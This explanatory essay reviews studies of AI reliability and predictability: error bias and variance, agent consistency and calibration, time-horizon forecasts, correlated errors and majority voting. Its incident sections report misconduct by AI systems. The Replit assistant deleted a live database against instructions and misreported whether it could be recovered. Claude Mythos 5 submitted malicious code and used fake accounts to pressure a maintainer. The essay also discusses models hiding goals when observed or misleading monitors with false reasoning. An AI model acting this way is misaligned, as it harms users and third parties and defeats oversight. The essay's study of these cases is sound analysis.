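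Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled everything the models learned. They used an optimizer, a conventional program that moves downhill in small steps, to seek the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The function curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. They recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's paths and trained small language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict each next step as a string of digits.

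They then ran each model from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, with each step starting where the model's previous step had ended. Bias was the distance between the lowest point and the model's average end point. Variance was how widely the end points were scattered around that average.

Larger models ended closer to the bottom, and they reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Smaller models followed the correct path for a while and then got stuck, which limited how far their end points scattered.

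This variance, however, comes from differences between starting points, not from inconsistency across repeated runs. The models always chose the most likely next digit, so even the model with the highest error-incoherence would take exactly the same path every time it began from the same point. An observer with a copy of a model could therefore forecast every path it takes without error.

### Objections and replies

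Soon after the paper appeared, a writer who posts as RobertM criticized it in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM objects to using "incoherence" for the share of error due to variance, because the word means much more than that in ordinary English. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, but its errors would be tiny, and RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal coherently. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent under this measure.

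Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, agreed about the broken model. He thought the model with tiny errors would still be preferable, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary from run to run. He also said he and his colleagues had revised their blog post to make clear that the measure concerns only the makeup of the error. It does not measure the error's size or how similar a model's successful runs are to each other. In another reply, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

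RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about model size. RobertM reads the results as mostly showing that coherence stays the same or increases as models grow. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the paper's three comparisons show a clear link between greater intelligence and greater error-incoherence.

Those two comparisons are the optimizer experiment and a survey that he first published in 2023. In the survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey records opinions, and the optimizer experiment compares starting points instead of runs. Of the three comparisons, only the one with mixed results measures repeated runs of language models, so RobertM's reading of the evidence on size is more accurate.

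The two also disagree about a model that deceives its developers. RobertM thinks the paper assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model's behavior would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its hidden goal. If it behaves well whenever it might be observed, its measured bias will be low.

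*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and fixes, into a single number. Two models could then have the same error-incoherence but need quite different fixes.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for failures by 2025 models on long tasks with a known right answer. They acknowledge that they could measure much less where the goal is open-ended or hidden. They also expect bias to dominate if developers train a model on the wrong objective, because a very capable model would achieve that objective consistently.

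### The agent reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues measured a wider range of properties of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks in the validation set of the GAIA benchmark, which cover three levels of difficulty and require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They also used airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to simulated customers and changes their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

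Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' measured calibration in particular. An agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Some of agents' apparent unpredictability may therefore come from errors in the test.

The study has twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | How Rabanser and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources | Five runs of every task |
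| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions, relative to normal accuracy | Five paraphrases of each task, tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changes in data formats |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are | A language model reads the record of each run |

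A format change might turn "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" and rename the field that contains it. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study, describes an error in the consistency score that was corrected after the release of an early version. The old formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so an agent that completed a task four times out of five scored the same as one that completed it three times. Under the new formula, those results score 0.36 and 0.04.

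The final version also blocks three ways agents could find the GAIA answers. One file contained the answers, some folder names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and several websites had copies of the answer key. The results described here come from this version.

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA they were no more reliable.

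The gap between the two trends is hard to interpret by itself because accuracy and reliability are on different scales. An agent that fails every task and reports zero confidence has an accuracy of zero but perfect scores for outcome consistency and calibration. A weak agent therefore has less room to improve in reliability than in accuracy. Among the agents on the tracker, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 for the least accurate, which completes 17% of its tasks, to 0.87 for one that completes 75%.

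Most models were highly robust to tool faults and format changes. Paraphrasing caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a request slightly differently may begin a completely different web search. Customer service agents have few valid actions to choose from, so a misreading does less damage.

Safety, like calibration and robustness, generally improved with model size. The least accurate agent followed all the rules on 67% of tasks, and the four most accurate did so on 94% to 99%. Consistency often did not improve with size. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

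The test settings may have affected the measured consistency. Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, which removes deliberate randomness and leaves only small effects such as rounding differences on busy servers. Reasoning models don't let users control the temperature, so they ran with their usual settings. If those settings include random sampling, the comparison understates how consistent reasoning models would be under equal conditions. Even so, they were generally more reliable than the other models.

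### How consistency changes as agents improve

If an agent completes a task with probability $p$, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2p-1)^2=1-4p(1-p).$$

The consistency score is 0.64 at a success rate of 10%, 0 at 50%, and 0.64 at 90%. It is lowest at 50%, where outcomes are hardest to forecast. As agents improve at a kind of task, their consistency can therefore fall at first, which looks like a tradeoff, and then rise as they master the task.

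This pattern is slightly less clear with five runs because they can't split evenly between successes and failures. A task with a true success rate of 50% therefore gets an average score of 0.2 instead of 0.

Agents also differ in how their successes are spread across tasks. An agent with 50% accuracy has a consistency score of 0 if it has an even chance of solving each task, and 1 if it always solves the same half. At an overall accuracy of $a$, average consistency can be anywhere from $(2a-1)^2$ to 1.

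The figures on the Princeton tracker can be used to check whether real agents follow the pattern. The last column of the table is a simple prediction, $1-\tfrac{4}{3}a(1-a)$, which assumes that for every agent, a third of the variation in outcomes is between runs of the same task and the rest is between tasks.

| Accuracy | Number of agents | Average outcome consistency | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
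| 17% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 28% | 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 62–71% | 3 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As accuracy increases, consistency falls and then rises, much as the formula predicts. The four most accurate agents are the most consistent, but the middle group is less consistent than the weakest agent, so comparing only those two would suggest that capability reduces consistency. The top four are also more consistent than the formula predicts, so their higher accuracy does not fully explain their consistency. In these agents, less of the remaining variation is between runs of the same task.

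Fifteen agents are a small sample, and they differ in manufacturer, age and design as well as in accuracy. Two agents near 50% accuracy score 0.55 and 0.73, so accuracy alone leaves much of the variation unexplained. The figures also combine two very different benchmarks. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2026, so the pattern may not hold for models released later that year.

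GAIA's difficulty levels provide another test, because the same agent has a different success rate at each level. Rabanser and colleagues mostly found that consistency either rose steadily or fell steadily as tasks became harder, depending on the model. They note that one might instead expect agents to be least consistent on medium tasks, reliably solving the easy ones and reliably failing the hard ones.

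This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, which predicts a dip at the medium level only if an agent's success rate is close to 50% there. If all the tasks at a level were equally hard for the agent, the scores would look like this:

| Success rate on easy / medium / hard tasks | Outcome consistency on easy / medium / hard tasks |
|---|---|
| 90% / 70% / 50% | 0.64 / 0.16 / 0 |
| 70% / 50% / 30% | 0.16 / 0 / 0.16 |
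| 40% / 20% / 5% | 0.04 / 0.36 / 0.81 |

If this explanation is right, strong agents should become less consistent as tasks get harder, and weak agents should become more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the increases in consistency to low accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. The mixed results by level fit the explanation, but they are weaker evidence for it than a dip in consistency would have been. A stricter test would check whether each model's consistency changes in the direction its own success rates predict.

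### Consistency in actions and costs

An agent can reach the same result by different routes, so outcome consistency reveals little about its actions. Rabanser and colleagues used two scores to compare an agent's actions across runs of the same task. One measures whether the agent used the same types of action in similar proportions, and the other whether it took them in the same order. All 15 agents scored higher on types of action (0.77 to 0.90) than on order (0.58 to 0.78).

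On the tracker, the four most accurate agents reach the same outcome across runs more consistently than the other eleven, but are about as consistent in the order of their actions. Their outcome consistency averages 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the others, while the averages for action order are 0.72 and 0.70. This matches Yudkowsky's claim that an observer can foresee a strong player's victory but not the moves, although these scores compare runs of the same agent and don't test an observer's predictions.

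Irregular paths are sometimes appropriate. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in some games is deliberately random, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool should give varied answers. Irregular paths are a bigger problem when an auditor has to check every step or a customer pays for each one. On harder GAIA tasks, most models used resources less consistently, and the Gemini models and many of the Claude models also took far more actions. The cost of running an agent may therefore be hardest to predict on the most expensive tasks.

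### Agents' confidence in their own work

Calibration, which compares an agent's stated confidence with its success rate, showed one of the clearest improvements in the study. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained for it deliberately. But calibration can also improve because accuracy does. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task is off by 63 percentage points if it succeeds on 17% of tasks, but has no gap if it succeeds on 80%.

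If we crudely assume that every agent always reports 80% confidence, the calibration score we calculate is within 0.12 of the actual score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 12 of the 15 agents on the tracker. The three exceptions are the most accurate agents, and their actual calibration is worse than this assumption predicts. Much of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore have come from solving more tasks, although this doesn't show that the agents reported 80% every time.

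Discrimination is the probability that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, with guessing giving 0.5. It is a better test of self-knowledge, because an agent can't do well on it by being equally confident about everything. Discrimination has generally improved in newer models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has become worse in some of the most recent models. One agent with an overall accuracy of 80% scores only 0.54, so its confidence barely helps a user find the tasks it got wrong.

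The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, leads to a similar conclusion. If an agent ignored the details of each task and always reported its own average success rate $a$, its Brier score would be $a(1-a)$. Only three of the 15 agents did better than that.

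## How well AI success and failure can be forecast, and what incidents add

An agent's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which tasks it will complete, so users need other ways to forecast its success. They can judge how hard a task looks, use a program trained on the agent's past results, or extrapolate a trend. These methods predict average performance better than the outcome of a single task. They help least with rare, harmful behavior, which observers mostly learn about from incidents.

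### Human expectations of difficulty

People who delegate work usually assume that anyone who can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 32 language models from 2020 to 2023. Ten were from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BigScience's BLOOM family. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results describe older systems, not current ones.

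| Task | What the model had to do | What makes it hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little-known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own ratings |
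| Text changes | Extract or rearrange information, such as the domain of an email address | Amount of text and editing |

Zhou and colleagues asked people how likely others were to fail at such questions, and used the answers to put all five tasks on one scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, and "ngiotuq" about 50. The researchers gave the models each question in 15 wordings.

Human expectations of difficulty were informative, since the models generally got fewer answers right as difficulty rose. But the models were unreliable even on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The only exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

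Training the models to follow instructions also changed how they failed. The early models often produced output that nobody could mistake for a correct answer, because it wasn't an answer. The later models nearly always answered, and their wrong answers usually looked sensible. In a second study, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. Their checks were reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

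Whether this counts as a loss of reliability depends on the measure. Suppose an early model answers 20% of questions correctly, 20% wrongly and avoids the rest, while its successor gets 55% right and 42% wrong. The successor gives about twice as many wrong answers, but when it does answer, it is slightly more likely to be right (57% instead of 50%). The later models also gave steadier results when the wording changed.

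Zhou and colleagues warn against blaming size or instruction training as such. Developers had rewarded high benchmark scores and penalized hedged answers, so other training goals might have produced different results. Their study left out models that use tools or reason at length. In a companion document, they collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a collection of failures can't show how often they occur.

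### Forecasting from the demands of a task

A single difficulty score can't show the different ways in which tasks are hard. A puzzle about what one person falsely believes may require a lot of social understanding and no arithmetic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study by an overlapping team, rates each question on 18 scales: eleven for abilities such as logical reasoning, five for fields of knowledge, one for how unusual the question is, and one for how much work it bundles together. Bundling matters because small risks add up. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

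Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". A language model rates each question's demands, following written rules that people can also apply. The AI system under study gets an ability score on each of the same scales, which is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is that the system will fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2.

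To forecast success and failure, the researchers trained a separate assessor for each of 15 language models, using that model's results on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The assessor's only inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They scored each assessor by discrimination, which measures how well it separates successes from failures. A forecast based only on the model's average accuracy would score 0.5.

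The assessor's discrimination averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unseen tasks, and 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. Its probabilities were well calibrated, off by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. Another assessor, made by training a language model on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on unseen benchmarks. It also needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the first assessor needed four seconds on a laptop chip.

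The results for individual models bear directly on the supposed tradeoff:

| Model | Accuracy | Discrimination, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 22% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 46% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
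| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Among the LLaMA models, the more capable ones were easier to forecast, even on unfamiliar benchmarks. The reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, did not follow this pattern. On new benchmarks, o1 was much harder to forecast than the less accurate GPT-4o.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the questions. Too few were beyond o1's ability, so its remaining failures had little to do with the rated demands. Faulty questions and grading errors also limit how accurate any forecast can be. But a shortage of hard questions can't be the whole explanation, because the small Qwen reasoning model failed 44% of the questions and was the hardest model to forecast on new benchmarks. Reasoning models' results seem to carry over less regularly to new benchmarks,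 perhaps because their training improves some skills much more than others.

A later paper by other researchers, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the scales to pick a small set of questions that can stand in for a large benchmark. This saves computing but doesn't test whether the forecasts hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

### Feeling able to predict a system

A good forecasting tool helps only if people know when their own forecasts are bad. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system feels to its users. They rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with six statements, including "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior".

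In the main experiment, 200 people studied a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It makes systematic mistakes, such as labeling "Wasn't good..." as positive. After seeing 20 examples, the participants predicted its labels for new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire. Some participants studied a version with random noise added to the word scores, which made it behave erratically.

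Noise made people's predictions significantly worse, but they didn't report that the program felt less predictable. Some participants saw explanations showing which words had mattered most, either as colored highlights or as bar charts of the same numbers. The highlights made the program feel more predictable than the charts did, but didn't improve predictions. People who trusted the program more tended to predict it less accurately.

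Across all participants, the simple correlation between feeling and accuracy was 0.05, close to zero. A more flexible analysis that also included trust and other factors showed a modest link.

The questionnaire can detect erratic behavior. In an earlier experiment by Schuff and colleagues, an invented program sorted colored shapes into classes A and B, and people's ratings did depend on how much of its behavior they had seen and how consistent it was. The results may differ because people have no opinion about which class a red triangle belongs to, whereas they can judge the mood of a restaurant review themselves and may assume that the program will agree.

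Only 25 people saw each level of noise, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in the ratings. It also didn't involve a language model. But people have opinions about most of what they ask a chatbot, so the same illusion could easily arise there. So if users in a survey called a new model more predictable, that would be weak evidence that it is.

### Why training loss is easier to forecast than an ability

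Developers have had more success in forecasting a whole model's average performance. During its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how much probability it failed to give the right ones. Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computing power $C$, roughly as

$$L(C)=E+\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $E$ is the part no model can remove and the constants $A$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to small models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

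Loss is forecastable partly because it averages over an enormous number of tokens, so irregularities in particular skills largely cancel out. But this averaging also hides individual skills. Arithmetic, for example, makes up such a tiny share of ordinary text that a model could learn it with almost no effect on the loss.

A second difficulty is that a task usually requires many correct steps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $q$, independently, it gets all $n$ right with probability $q^n$. For a 100-token answer, even a narrow forecast that $q$ will be between 97% and 99% implies a success rate anywhere between 5% and 37%.

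This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size suddenly did well. If abilities really appeared that way, tests on small models would give no warning. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for the same answers, the improvement often looked gradual.

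The reply weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable in principle, but it doesn't make them easy to predict. A user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from an almost correct one, so the jump in usefulness is real. A forecaster must also know in advance which gradual measure to track, and on some tasks performance gets worse with size before it gets better. Later training, tools and longer reasoning now change what a model can do after the loss curve ends, which makes loss an even weaker guide to ability.

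### Time horizons

The best-known forecasts of ability use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's success rate depends on those times, and read off the task length at which it falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. The curve has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

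where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls.

For GPT-5, METR put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, and with it the rest of the curve:

| Success rate the user needs | Longest task, in human time |
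|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve, so they are rough. They do show how little a 50% horizon says about dependable use.

The curve also shows how progress changes which tasks have predictable outcomes. GPT-5's predicted success rate is between 20% and 80% on tasks that take a person between 25 minutes and about 12 hours, so users can't confidently forecast those outcomes from length alone. If a successor had ten times the horizon and the same $\beta$, the success rate on half-hour tasks would rise from 78% to 96%, making their outcomes easier to forecast. But outcomes on 20-hour tasks would become harder to forecast, because the success rate would rise from 15% to 53%. The shortest and longest tasks with uncertain outcomes would both be ten times longer than before, so the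 ratio between their lengths would stay the same.

Time horizons have grown quickly and fairly steadily. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

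Forecasts from a steady trend can still be far off, because errors in the growth rate compound. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days that year. From a one-hour horizon in March 2025, the historical rate gives about 7.5 hours for November 2026, and the faster rate gives about 23 hours.

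It can be hard to tell whether a forecast has failed, as one careful forecaster's record shows. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. That measurement was noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, but it had changed its tasks since March, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

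Much of this uncertainty affects the level of the trend more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

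### Where the trend stops applying

A trend in software tasks may not hold elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the speedup might not extend to other fields. Programming and mathematics are well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that has driven many recent gains, because a computer can check the answers.

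Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the parts of METR's November tests that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A user who knew only that a model could handle a 27-hour programming task would probably not have expected these results.

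Success also varies widely within a single workplace. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds the figures for longer tasks:

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
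| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

In both rows, the agents became more capable and their results became harder to forecast from the success rate alone. The best possible Brier score for such a forecast worsened from 0.18 to 0.25 on the shorter tasks and from 0.11 to 0.23 on the longer ones, because this score worsens whenever a success rate rises toward 50%.

Knowing the kind of task helps a good deal in forecasting whether an agent will succeed. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. That 54-point gap is about five times the 11-point gap between the two bands of task length. If an agent's tasks were split equally between these two kinds, an observer who knew only the overall success rate of 52% would get a Brier score of 0.25, while one who also knew each task's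 kind would get 0.18.

These estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Both effects matter to anyone who applies the figures outside OpenAI, but neither would matter much to a manager there forecasting next month's results.

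### When models make the same mistakes

Results from one model can also help forecast another's. In *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that the errors of many language models become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. Two models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never miss the same question.

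*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found, on a small scale, that the models got nearly everything right, but that models from different companies gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions. Overlapping training data could explain this. But some of the errors concerned scientific knowledge that is still changing, so models may share those "errors" because the answer key is out of date.

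Shared errors make forecasting easier, since an observer who knows which questions one model got wrong can expect the next model to get them wrong too. They also make it riskier to use one model to check another. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a user investigates only when they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about a third of those, so the user misses errors on 0.3% of questions. If their errors are identical, the user misses errors on 10% of questions. Real models lie between these extremes, and Goel and colleagues' result suggests that their errors become more alike as models improve.

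The two-model system can then be quite predictable on each question even as its failures become more damaging. An analyst with the full record can predict the system better, but that doesn't help a user who relies on disagreement between the models as a warning.

### Incidents as case reports

Incidents reveal failures that benchmark designers didn't think to look for. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding assistant. By his account, the assistant deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes. It also told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced safeguards, including a separation between test and live databases.

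In medicine, this would be called a case report, which proves that something can happen and often suggests why. Lemkin's case shows that a plain instruction did not reliably stop an assistant that had the power to delete a live database. It can't be used to estimate how often assistants with the same power ignored the same instruction, because there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

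Not knowing the number of agent sessions matters most when people infer a trend from a series of incidents. Suppose reporters find 10 serious failures in one year and 40 in the next, while the number of sessions grows from one million to ten million. Reported failures have quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million sessions to 4. Without the session counts, the same reports are consistent with a rising, falling or unchanged rate.

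Even if researchers knew the number of sessions, that would not be enough to compare models. Companies give more capable agents longer tasks and wider permissions, so the same rate of mistakes can do more damage. Better monitoring also reveals incidents that would once have gone unnoticed, and a failure by a famous model attracts more attention. To show that capability itself makes agents less predictable, researchers would need to run stronger and weaker agents on the same tasks with the same permissions, and count every run.

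### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Some of these counts are available for an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit such work were off.

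Some of the agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

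The institute noticed the problem when its security team saw data leaving a test system. It then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge by several models. Ten runs contained such actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, contained them. If those 43 runs are among the 122, only one of the other models' 79 runs did.

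With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 on this challenge could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. This rate covers a single challenge, which the institute reviewed because something had already gone wrong there, so the average over all its tests is probably lower. The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. Even a clean record would have been limited evidence, because a model that shows no such behavior in 43 runs could still show it in as many as 7% of runs.

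To understand the behavior, the institute's researchers replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 again attacked frequently. The behavior that surprised everyone in July was therefore fairly regular, and running these simulations beforehand could have provided a useful warning. The limits on forecasting an agent in a changed environment apply only to observers who can't recreate the change.

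The model's own statements would have been a poor substitute for the replays. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. When the researchers described a situation and asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situation.

The researchers had asked the model whether an attack would do harm, not to predict its own conduct, but a developer might well take the answer as reassurance. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because a monitor who reads a model's reasoning may accept its claim that no real people are involved.

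Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models behave worse. However, they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If training explains it, the lower rate should carry over to real use, but if the models held back because they recognized a test, their rate in real use remains unknown. It is also hard to predict whether suspecting a test makes a model attack less or more, because Mythos 5 treated its belief that it was in a simulation as a reason to go ahead.

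## Design choices that buy predictability, and what they cost

Developers can make a system more predictable without changing the underlying model. They can run it several times, check its work, let it decline some tasks or give it fewer tools. Each choice improves a particular kind of predictability but has a drawback, usually more computing power, more time or tasks left undone.

### Averaging and voting

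Averaging repeated samples reduces errors that change from run to run. Hägele and colleagues measured this with o4-mini on the GPQA science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question, each with a probability for every option, then averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 and compared ten groups of each size. The variance of the averages fell in proportion to one over the group size. The bias did not change, because averaging can't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run.

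Users usually want one answer instead of a list of probabilities, so developers often take a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. If a question has two options and each of five independent runs is right with probability $p$, the vote is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

Taking a majority vote over several runs can make a model more consistent but also wrong more often. With five independent runs and two possible answers, voting raises a success rate of 0.8 to 0.94 but lowers a rate of 0.4 to 0.32. With 101 runs, the rate of 0.4 falls to about 0.02. Two of these 101-run votes would agree about 96% of the time, compared with 52% for two single runs.

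Voting often lowers accuracy on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. These losses don't show in average accuracy, which rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger.

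Neither model had been trained to reason at length. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), reasoning makes errors rarer, but the errors that remain fall more often on the same wrong option, where voting can't remove them. Polling different models has a similar weakness because their errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

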